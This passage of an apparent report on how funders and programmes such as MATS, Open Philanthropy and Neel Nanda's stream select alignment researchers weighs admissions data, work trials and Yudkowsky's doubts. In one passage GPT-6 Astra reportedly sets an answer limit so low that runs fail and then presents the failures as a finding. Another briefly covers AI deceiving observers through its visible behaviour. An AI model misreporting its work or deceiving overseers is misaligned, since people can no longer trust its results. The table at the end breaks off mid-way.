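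Explaining 23% or 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 or 0.34. Those correlations are decent, given that structured interviews, the best single method in ordinary hiring, have an average validity of 0.42, and that MATS's figures come from fellows who had already beaten more than nine in ten applicants. Like most employers, MATS still can't rank people accurately before they arrive.

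Most of the useful information seems to have come from the central reviewers, who scored each applicant's research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in intakes 8 and 9, or about 12% in each after the same correction. MATS also had a language model sort the skills on each CV into familiar, applied and expert, and counted them. The counts explained 5% and 6%, or about 1% after the correction. The summer 2026 composite used a fuller set of marks than these counts, so the comparison doesn't show that it is worse than the old reviewers' scores. But MATS switched to the composite without evidence that it predicts ratings.

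References also seemed to predict selection better than performance. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 20% of summer 2026 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation made a mentor's list, compared with 7% of those without one. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows in the previous intake with such a referee got an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. With 86 fellows, that gap could be due to chance, and knowing about the referee didn't improve on the predictions from reviewers' scores. Applicants who named a machine learning academic as a referee were more likely to make a list in 2026, but fellows in the previous intake who had named one got ratings half a point lower than the rest. Here, too, people with a respected referee may have needed fewer other strengths to get in.

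### What the ratings measure

All these results depend on mentors' ratings of four qualities, which contain less information than four independent measures would. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. If the four were unrelated, no factor would account for more than about 25%. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow's experiments also tends to give high marks for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment.

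MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every judgment. Another possible explanation is that good researchers really are good at several things, and the ratings can't separate the two. Either way, a test of one narrow skill is unlikely to predict the ratings well.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, a study of two large samples of job ratings, found that the type of rater (a boss or a colleague, for example) explains much more of the variation in ratings than psychologists had believed, and general performance much less. MATS fellows work with different mentors on different projects, so a strict mentor or an unlucky project can lower a good fellow's rating, and no application data could predict that.

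Other measures of success barely correlate with mentors' ratings. Fellows write a research plan (called an SRP or FRP) during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS reports in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* that the correlations between these grades and mentors' ratings were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in intakes 7 to 9. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. A selector could therefore improve on one of these measures without improving on the others, and mentors' ratings may not capture what matters for alignment.

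The ratings are least useful at the very top. A MATS staff member writing about the summer 2023 programme thought it plausible that the best one to five scholars produced most of its impact. But 40% of fellows in intake 9 had an average rating of 8 or more out of 10, so a high rating does not identify the few best.

The ratings also don't show clearly whether a lower acceptance rate has brought in better fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for intakes 6 to 9, which MATS describes as stable. The last rise is larger than chance would usually produce, but the mentors had changed as well as the fellows. Mentors may also judge fellows against others they have seen, in which case the average could stay at about 7.3 even if the fellows improved. The falling acceptance rate is itself weak evidence of better fellows, since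 it would also fall if MATS had mainly attracted more applicants with no real chance of admission.

### Predicting publications

MATS records which alumni have published, a measure that doesn't depend on a mentor's impression. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS used application data to predict who would publish at least one paper after the programme. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in each of intakes 6 to 9.

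These high figures provide almost no evidence that the applications predict publication, because the samples had only 21 to 87 people and MATS again tested each formula on the same people it had used to fit it. In intake 9, 13 of the 87 fellows had published, and MATS reports an AUC of 0.753. By a rough calculation, nine random predictors fitted to a group like that would give an AUC of about 0.75. The other intakes had smaller samples, so chance could inflate their figures even more. MATS itself warns that the figures would be lower for people whose data were not used to fit the formulas.

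MATS singles out one predictor, the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications, which contributed most in intakes 8 and 9. People who have published before will plausibly publish again. But intake 9 had had only about six months to publish, so the result favours people who arrived with a nearly ready project or joined a fast-moving mentor.

### The research-taste test and AI misuse

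In summer 2026, many empirical streams also tested research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Applicants assessed a research direction in an invented scenario. This test is more relevant to a funder than a coding test, because choosing problems is a large part of research and olympiads don't test that skill.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the work test predicted who made a mentor's list with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite among the same 393 people. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so they seem to measure different things. Using both raised the AUC to 0.67, but a gain of that size could be due to chance.

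| Grade | People | Average score | Made a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Mentors seem to have known the grades when they made their lists, so the table partly shows how much they trusted the test. The test was also optional for each stream, and the people who took it were stronger to begin with. Mentors listed 26% of them, compared with 11% of those who didn't take it. Nobody yet knows whether a high grade on the test predicts good research.

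The 24 people flagged for misusing AI (last row) scored as well on average as the group with the top grade, which is a warning for anyone planning a similar test. Only three of them made a mentor's list, but about 11 would have if mentors had treated them like others with similar scores. MATS can't know how many people used AI without getting caught, and some of them may be among the 55 with the top grade.

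AI writing was much more common in the application essays. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* used the AI detector Pangram, which flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Most applicants had to explain how they ranked the risks from AI. Of those whose explanation was flagged, 5% made a mentor's list, compared with 10% of those whose explanation was classified as entirely human. Pangram makes mistakes, particularly with non-native English speakers who use AI only to edit their text. MATS had no explicit policy on such use, so the 772 applicants were not necessarily cheating.

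### Where the alumni went

MATS's own pages give a much more favourable picture than its admissions data. In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. It also counts more than 200 papers by participants, with over 12,300 citations.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of survey respondents from the first four programmes were working on alignment, but only 72 people responded, 46% of those programmes' alumni. The true share would be 36% if none of the other alumni worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply.

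In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, which MATS describes as skewed towards successful people who had stayed in touch. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS therefore gives people career opportunities as well as identifying people who could have found them unaided. That makes the programme more valuable, but it also makes alumni careers poor evidence of how well MATS selects.

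A job in AI safety is also a much lower standard than exceptional research, and many of the applicants MATS turned down may have such jobs too. MATS could find out by following the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list and comparing them with the fellows mentors ranked just above them.

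## Long trials at alignment organisations

MATS could predict little about how mentors would rate its fellows from what it knew before they arrived. Selectors can instead watch candidates do the job for weeks or months before choosing. In ordinary hiring, such tryouts have an estimated validity of 0.44, though the evidence is old. The two best-described trials connected with AI safety are one that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran in 2018 and one that the researcher Neel Nanda runs for his MATS stream.

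### Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts to study questions such as how well its past grants had worked and whether it was focusing on the right causes. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led the search, describes a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial.

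| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumé and apparent agreement with the mission | More than 100 |
| Best results on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired after the trial | 4 |
| Hired without a trial | 1 |

Muehlhauser does not say how many people applied in total, though one applicant thought it was many hundreds. The 12 trialists started in September. Nearly all of them did the same large project, evaluating the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, and at least one other project that suited their specialism.

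In most cases, staff didn't feel they knew who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted they could find out in much less than four to six weeks, even with a better process. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so staff had no finished examples to show the trialists and had trouble explaining what they wanted.

Open Philanthropy adapted some of its work tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser found these tests fair and reliable but not very close to the job. A new test that imitated the evaluation of a grant was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. One applicant did so well on the tests that Open Philanthropy hired them without a trial.

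Staff clearly learned things from the trial that the tests had not shown, but whether their final judgments were right is less clear. Muehlhauser was writing within months of the hires, too early to know how they would do, and nobody could say how the eight rejected trialists would have done. Open Philanthropy was also looking for people who could do the work straight away, with little training. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people it turned down could excel there later, so the trial may have been better at finding people who were ready than at finding the most able.

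### What the trial cost

Open Philanthropy paid applicants for the work tests. Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with moving, and those who got no offer received three months' severance pay. Twelve three-month trials come to 36 months of salary, and severance for eight people would add 24. The total is 60 months of pay for four hires, or 15 months per hire, excluding staff time.

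Some applicants gave their own accounts in the discussion of *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a post about organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Two people whom Open Philanthropy rejected after an early test had spent 16 and 22 hours on their applications. A third, who reached a second interview, had spent about 20 hours and received $1,100. This applicant guessed that staff had spent about 500 hours marking the research test and interviewing those who did well on it.

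The post's author had applied for 20 jobs in a year, which took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, without getting an offer. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything. Another applicant could afford a similar search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents who could house them if it failed.

Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the long process had driven away fewer good people than he had feared. But a low percentage of all applicants can hide a high rate of withdrawal at the last stage. Five of the 17 people invited to the trial did not take part, and the one person hired without a trial accounts for at most one of them. If 800 people had applied, the other four would be 0.5% of all applicants but almost a quarter of those Open Philanthropy most wanted to see.

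The figure also leaves out people who never applied because they couldn't leave a job or move for three months. About 30% of the 58 best performers needed a visa to work in the United States, which Open Philanthropy found hard to arrange at the time.

Coverage depended even more on who heard about the job, because a trial can only assess people who apply. Of the 58, 90% had heard about it through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none through cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought three of the five people hired might well not have applied without personal encouragement.

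### What Open Philanthropy did next

The trialists found the programme more stressful than Open Philanthropy had expected, partly because they didn't know how staff would judge them. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that the trials had been harder than hoped and that the organisation would run fewer at once in 2019. It planned to try out far fewer people and to fit each trial to the person.

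Open Philanthropy's later accounts concentrate on short work tests. *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* reports that impressive résumés were surprisingly bad at predicting test results. Range restriction probably explains some of this, because only people who had passed a basic screen took the tests. In its *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff said the hiring process took two to three months and that only a minority of hires came through referrals or active networking.

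Two staff members who had each run several rounds added in the same session that without the top few candidates, they would often have hired nobody or far fewer people. They evidently saw a large gap between the best candidates and the next best. The gap may not have been real, and one of them suspected that the hiring bar had been too high.

The newest account, Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), describes paid tests that can take five hours each. Markers don't know whose work they are reading, and marking a full round can take a week. Language models have made writing ability harder to assess, so Coefficient Giving is designing tests of judgment in complicated situations and trying formats such as video. The account doesn't mention a three-month trial.

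Other employers in this area use "work trial" for something much shorter. *Our Hiring Process*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a paid assessment of five to ten hours, which it also calls a work trial. Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* gives unusually full numbers, although the organisation promotes charitable giving and was hiring a research communicator. About 145 people applied, 24 took a two-hour test, five did an 11-hour trial, two reached the final interview and one got the job. Candidates spent about 100 hours in total on the test and the trial, whereas Open Philanthropy's trialists worked about 1,500 hours for each person hired from the trial. An 11-hour trial is much closer to a work-sample test than to two months of observation.

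### Neel Nanda's task and research sprint

Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His trial is closer to what a funder of alignment research needs, because the candidates do alignment research. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* describes the process for the programme that began in January 2026.

Applicants choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send in a write-up. They get up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda looks for a well-chosen problem, technical skill, clear writing and scepticism about one's own results. He most likes applications that teach him something new.

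About 32 people then enter a paid five-week online programme. They spend the first three weeks studying and trying small projects part-time, and the last two working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda keeps about eight of them, largely on their work in the sprint. These eight spend 12 weeks writing papers in pairs, with a 90-minute meeting with him each week. His stream in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme used a similar month of training and a sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same targets of about 32 and eight for summer 2026.

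Nanda asks so much of applicants mainly because he wants the most promising people rather than those with the best CVs, though he calls the process "super noisy". In one earlier round, five of the eight people he kept had little experience of interpretability, and he reports that they did very well. He also reports that all his recent scholars have published a paper from the programme at a leading machine-learning conference as joint first authors.

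That is a high publication rate, but Nanda's supervision must explain part of it. In the same earlier round, he helped another eight to ten people, whom he had not kept, to write papers based on their sprints. Five people who had done only the training phase found other MATS mentors through it. So many of the people he turned down could also do publishable work.

Nanda lets applicants use language models for everything, because he wants to see how well they would do research with the tools they would really have. The 12-hour task, like other take-home tests, may therefore reveal less about applicants as models improve. Two weeks of work with a partner is probably harder to hand over to a model.

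### The 23 trainees

For summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central admissions. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the two methods.

| Central score | Trainees | Average score | On at least one mentor's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | 2.87 | 5 (56%) |
| Failed | 14 | 2.12 | 8 (57%) |

Trainees who had failed the central screen were as likely to make a mentor's list as those who had passed it. Eight who had failed made a list, but this shows only that a mentor decided to take them, not that selecting on the score would have excluded eight good researchers. The mentor in these cases was probably Nanda, choosing on the basis of his own task and sprint. Counting his choices as successes assumes that his method works, which is the point in dispute.

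MATS makes the opposite mistake when it concludes that the score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. The bar is a cut-off on that same score, so the conclusion only restates that they scored low.

Some of the eight may have impressed someone else. According to MATS, Arthur Conmy, another mentor there, also planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda didn't take. His would be a second opinion but not a fully independent one, because he works for Nanda at Google DeepMind and would be choosing from people Nanda had picked for the sprint.

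The two methods probably disagree because the central score gives less credit for research in a distant field. A physicist with no background in interpretability would lose points for this, whereas Nanda would judge the same person on the 12-hour task. With this discount, a research mark of 3 out of 4 counts as 1.8 and the total falls by 0.6, which is most of the 0.75 gap between the two groups' averages.

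The group is also too small to show that the central score is useless among his trainees. The margins of error run from about 30% to 80% in both rows, and MATS warns against reading much into this sample. To find out which method is better, someone would have to judge the later research of people chosen by only one method, preferably without knowing which one.

### How much a trial can improve the choice

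The share of people a selector keeps limits how much even a perfect trial can raise the hit rate. Nanda keeps a quarter of the people on trial, so the hit rate can at most quadruple. Open Philanthropy hired a third of its trialists, so its rate could at most have tripled. The 12-week MATS fellowship is also a kind of trial. *Applying to MATS* explains that fellows need their mentor's endorsement and a favourable double-blind review to get a funded extension. But MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply for one, so this trial can raise the hit rate by at most about a quarter.

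The result of a trial depends on the project and the supervisor as well as the researcher. Suppose a researcher's ability accounts for 16% of the variation in how well projects go, the supervisor for 24%, and luck with the project for the other 60%, and that all three are normally distributed. The table shows how well a selector could judge ability, and how often the best of 32 people would be among the eight kept.

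| What the selector sees | Validity | Approximate chance of keeping the best person |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 0.40 | 57% |
| Four projects under one supervisor | 0.54 | 70% |
| Four projects under four supervisors | 0.66 | 80% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a longer trial under the same supervisor helps less than it seems to. The result of Nanda's sprint depends on one project, one judge and the candidate's partner. Nanda will supervise the candidates he selects, so it makes sense for him to choose people who do well under him in particular. A funder whose grantees will work with someone else should give the result less weight.

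### Who pays, and who can take part

A five-week trial is much cheaper than a fellowship. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an earlier year, gives the stipend for Nanda's training phase as $4,200 in one place and $4,800 in another. At those rates, 32 trainees would cost $134,000 to $154,000, or $17,000 to $19,000 for each of the eight he keeps. In its call for winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, so a full 12-week fellowship could cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel.

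Only the application task is unpaid. Every 100 applicants spend about 1,200 hours on it in total, and most are rejected. Nanda tries to make the task worthwhile even for unsuccessful applicants, and says some of them enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. The median trainee rates the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings come only from people who got in, and Nanda acknowledges that some find the competition for eight places very stressful.

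Employers of this kind usually pay for long tests and trials, according to 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently*, but payment solves only part of the problem of access. Someone with a full-time job still has to find two free weeks for the sprint, and most of Nanda's events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, the middle of the night in much of Asia. An online trial at least avoids the visas and the move that Open Philanthropy's trial required.

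### The people turned down

Organisations mostly follow up the people they select. About five months after its spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 75% of the 36 scholars had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Without a comparable figure for people who did not get an extension, it is impossible to tell how much selection contributed to this rate.

Nanda's sprint would be unusually easy to study, because in each round about 24 people who weren't selected did the same exercise as the eight he kept. Comparing the two groups' careers wouldn't separate how well he selects people from how much they benefit from 12 weeks of his supervision. A fairer test would rank the 24 by sprint results and check, some years later, whether those near the top had done better research than those near the bottom.

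## Whether ability in other fields carries over to alignment research

Even a long trial needs someone who can tell good research from bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first alignment organisations, thinks almost nobody can do this for alignment research. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he also argues that funders can't get good alignment work by hiring people with impressive records in other fields.

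### Yudkowsky's two claims

Yudkowsky gives three reasons to doubt that "geniuses" from fields where results are quickly and clearly right or wrong will do well at alignment research. They may do worse when feedback is slow or missing. They chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if another field needed it more. And they probably lack the ability that alignment requires, because it is so rare. He describes this ability as noticing fatal difficulties without having them pointed out, and says he doesn't know how to teach it. His test is whether someone could have written his list of these difficulties unprompted.

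He also argues that the field has no "recognition function" for real progress. In his view, most researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, and their funders can't tell apparent success from real progress. He expects another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

One claim is that a strong record in a field such as mathematics poorly predicts success in alignment research. Another is that nobody can reliably tell who has done good alignment research. If only the first were true, a funder could try out many people and keep the few who did well. If only the second were true, former mathematicians might already be doing excellent alignment work that funders fail to notice.

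The claims also partly undermine each other. Without a criterion, no data could show that people with great records elsewhere do badly at alignment, so the claim about ability depends on Yudkowsky's judgement of the work he has seen. Nobody could check whether his test identifies good researchers either.

Yudkowsky's point about rarity is compatible with using records to choose people. He concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and well read are more likely to make core contributions than someone picked at random. A strong record can greatly raise the odds of success even if most people who have one fail, as with the invented test in the first section.

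Being unable to recognise good work can cost a funder more than a low success rate. Yudkowsky's example is paying each genius $5 million. Suppose one in 100 would make a core contribution. Each success would then cost $500 million. If the funder could recognise that person after spending $1 million on each of the 100, it could stop paying the other 99, and the total would fall to $104 million. A funder that can't recognise good work spends the full $500 million and still doesn't know which of the 100 to listen to.

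Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for promising large payments to anyone who produces good work, paid after the work is done. Such prizes would remove the need to predict who will succeed, but someone would still have to recognise the good work, and researchers would need another source of income until they were paid.

Some people who want to raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos for genes linked to high IQ, build on this argument. They reason that if even the ablest people alive mostly lack what alignment needs, the best hope may be to create even abler people. Yudkowsky himself supports human enhancement. But the plan also assumes that the missing ability becomes more common as intelligence rises. Funders would still lack a criterion for judging researchers, and might find enhanced researchers' work even harder to follow. Enhanced researchers could perhaps judge one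 another, but if they disagreed, a funder of ordinary intelligence would have to decide whom to believe.

### Work that can be checked

Much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing models, which give fairly quick feedback. For example, a researcher who claims to have made a model lie less can measure how often it lies, and others can repeat the test. Most applicants to MATS in summer 2026 chose this kind of work. A good record in engineering or experimental science should help predict how well someone will do it.

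Yudkowsky would probably answer that these are the problems on which people can appear to succeed. He argues that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so observing that behaviour can't show that it is safe. The disagreement is about whether results on today's models will hold for much more capable ones. If they do, alignment has a usable criterion for a large share of its research, but otherwise the field can measure who does good experiments without knowing who is helping to solve the problem.

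General ability has predicted success in many fields. Children in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on one exam later did well in science, law, medicine and business. International Mathematical Olympiad scores predicted success in mathematical research, where feedback is much slower than in a contest, so a record of solving problems quickly can help predict success in slower work. But alignment theorists often can't check their results the way mathematicians can check a finished proof.

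Achievement in one field predicts success in another less well than general ability does. Former IMO contestants have won very few scientific prizes outside mathematics, though most of the best probably stayed in mathematics and never competed for the others. All of these studies covered fields with an accepted way of recognising success. They give a funder reason to expect very able people to do better than average at alignment, but they can't show how much better.

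### Whether experts agree on quality

A field can manage without an objective measure if its experts agree. In ordinary complex jobs, two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at about 0.48. No comparable figure seems to exist for alignment research, although two experts could easily produce one by independently rating the same 50 papers.

Low agreement between experts would limit how well any predictor could appear to work. If two experts' ratings correlate at only 0.2, even a perfect measure of what all experts value in common would correlate at just 0.45 with one expert's ratings, but at 0.75 with the average of five experts' ratings. A funder could therefore test predictors much better against a panel's average rating, provided that the experts' disagreements were mostly random.

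Organisations in the field hire as if experts agree about candidates. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the main hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. The interviews show that employers trust certain people's judgement, but not that two such people would independently endorse the same candidate. The grades that MATS reviewers gave fellows' research plans were only weakly related to mentors' ratings.

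An argument about MATS in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, is more direct evidence of disagreement. Kidd wrote that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years, and cited acceptance rates, mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the quality of the typical participant had very obviously fallen, and that half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had dropped slightly, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones.

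These people had seen many of the same participants but disagreed even on the direction of change, largely because they valued different things. Habryka gave little weight to further skill in machine learning and a lot to understanding the risk, whereas Kidd's measures were mostly about technical ability. MATS's later analysis describes mentors' ratings as stable. Averaging a panel's opinions doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the result depends on how many people from each camp are on the panel.

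Both could also be right if newer participants are better on average but less varied. Suppose participants' quality had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 in the early programmes, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 in later ones. About 1% of the early participants would then score above 3, compared with about 0.35% of the later ones. A programme's average could therefore rise while its share of exceptional participants fell to about a third of what it was. Nobody has measured whether this happened at MATS.

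The experts could agree and still be wrong. One commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that start-ups get feedback from the market, while AI safety non-profits get theirs mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the same research does well with all three, experts may agree on its quality because that research is good for their careers. Even so, strong agreement between experts who work for different organisations and favour different approaches would count against Yudkowsky's claim about the criterion.

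The quality of research questions may be especially hard to agree on. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) showed political science doctoral students pairs of research proposals, one from an AI model and one condensed from a paper by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Without knowing which was which, the students judged which study design was more convincing and which proposal would teach us more about something important. They showed no consistent agreement on the importance of the questions. More experienced judges might have agreed more, but political science is a much older field than alignment, and its students have far more examples of successful work to learn from.

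### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Yudkowsky's argument applies to some kinds of alignment work more than others. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues used 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations to describe three kinds of researcher that MATS tries to find. They say the types are loose and experienced people often fit more than one.

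| Kind | Main strength | Suggested way to identify one |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | New ideas that link theory with experiments | Weeks of conversation with several experts |
| Iterator | Running many experiments quickly and learning from them | Papers, code and fast work on tests |
| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Management experience |

yams and colleagues name Paul Christiano as a Connector and Ethan Perez, who is known for a wide range of experiments, as an Iterator. They report that nearly all Iterators had proved themselves in another field before they entered AI safety. This suggests that a filter based on earlier records would have high coverage of good Iterators. It says nothing about the hit rate, because nobody counted the people with equally good records who came to alignment and did poorly.

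Their advice on tests is less convincing. They say that if two people get the same score on the CodeSignal coding test, the faster one is the better Iterator, but they give no data for this. Among MATS fellows, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' views of how well the fellows carried out research.

Connectors are much harder to find in advance. A few interviewees thought intelligence or coding tests would identify them, but most preferred long conversations with several experts. One suggested interviewing every applicant who passed a first screen, which might cost less than tests and work better. These are experts' opinions, and yams and colleagues did not compare the experts' predictions with later results. An expert may also mistake agreement with their own views for insight. One interviewee said the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

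In 2024 few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. Most small organisations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas and needed other people to run the experiments. The safety teams at large AI companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had yet run. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few established directions. Hiring people to run experiments is easier, because employers can see whether an experiment works. But these preferences also mean that someone with an important new idea may fail to get a job or grant for reasons unrelated to ability.

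Critics of MATS make a similar complaint about its admissions. The composite score for empirical applicants in summer 2026 had no separate mark for understanding how AI might cause a catastrophe. A programme that selects for technical skill may also lose people to other work. A commenter on Kidd's post helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant this commenter most clearly influenced left a job a few months later to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI.

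One defence is that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, so the field mainly needs people who can carry them out. Someone can also build a useful research tool without having thought much about human extinction. Critics answer that none of the existing ideas seems likely to solve alignment. The two sides disagree about how good the ideas are, and the field lacks a criterion for settling this. A written test of strategic understanding would be easy to add, but applicants could memorise the expected answers, and the test might reward agreement with whoever set it.

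### Which skills AI makes scarce

AI is changing the value of each of these skills. AI systems from two Chinese companies got full marks at the 2026 IMO, AFP reported in July. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae in October. An olympiad medal or a high coding score may still be a sign of general ability, but the skill it measures is no longer scarce. The evidence that medals are predictive also comes mostly from careers that took place before researchers had such tools.

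The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted Iterators then, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Experienced engineers were getting more out of AI than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code from it. MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

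Tests of recent models partly support this forecast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research and operations, and none met the standard it expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

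Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They tested only one technique, so the figure could be very different for another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, discuss a similar weakness found by the evaluation organisation METR. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

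But judgement includes several skills, and AI already has some of them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with about 43% as much computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. On this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

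Sherburn set the problems, so the result doesn't measure the ability to choose what to study. Hall and Myers tested both choosing a question and designing a study. Most leading models from 2026 beat Snyder's published papers on study design, whereas GPT-4 had done so only 9% of the time. Graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions. Because the graders didn't agree with one another about the questions, their preference is hard to interpret, and the skill of choosing questions is hard to train into a model.

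AI seems to be improving fastest on tasks where someone can score the result, because developers can train models on the score. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished alignment from fields with quick feedback. If both claims are right, AI will take over the work that resembles olympiads and coding tests, and people will be most needed for the work where olympiad and test results are least informative. A funder would then have good reason to test applicants' judgement directly.

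Some of that judgement can be tested. A funder could give applicants an AI-written report that contains a flaw like GPT-6 Astra's answer limit and see whether they notice it. Applicants could also predict the results of finished but unpublished experiments. yams and colleagues say that experienced Iterators make strong predictions of this kind. Both exercises have a correct answer, so they are easy to mark, but models may soon do well at them too. Choosing an important problem has no correct answer to mark against, so a test of it would again depend on experts' opinions. The research-taste test at MATS, for example, has so far been compared only with mentors' choices.

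The weaknesses of current models are poor evidence about which people to choose. They don't show that applicants with strong technical records lack judgement, and technical ability and judgement may well go together. They also don't show that judgement will stay scarce for as long as a grant lasts. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some of them still wanted four-week trials, because they could then try out four or five times as many people. A short trial makes sense for finding someone who can run experiments in a particular team, but a funder looking for a Connector would probably learn little from it.

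## What the cases have in common and what a funder can expect

Alignment research has no agreed criterion, so a funder has to base its expectations on fields and jobs that have one. The table compares the eight cases, using one predictor for each.

| Case | Age at measurement | Predictor | Criterion | Strength of prediction | Hit rate | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
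| Terman's children | Mostly 8–14 | IQ of about 140 or more | Nobel Prize | Unknown | 0 of 1,528 | Missed two known laureates | Laureates are too rare |
| SMPY | About 12 | Top 1 in 10,000 on the SAT | Tenure at a research university by 50 | 3 times the rate of the top 1 in 100 | 10.8% | Unknown (0.3% for doctorates) | High scorers also got more help |
| Olympiads | Under 20 | IMO gold medal | Major scientific prize | 12–15 times the rate of Caltech alumni | 1.8% | Under 4% | Weak outside mathematics |
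| The 2025 review | Teens | Competing internationally as a junior | Competing internationally as a senior | Odds ratio of 49 | 18% | 28% | The best data are on sport |
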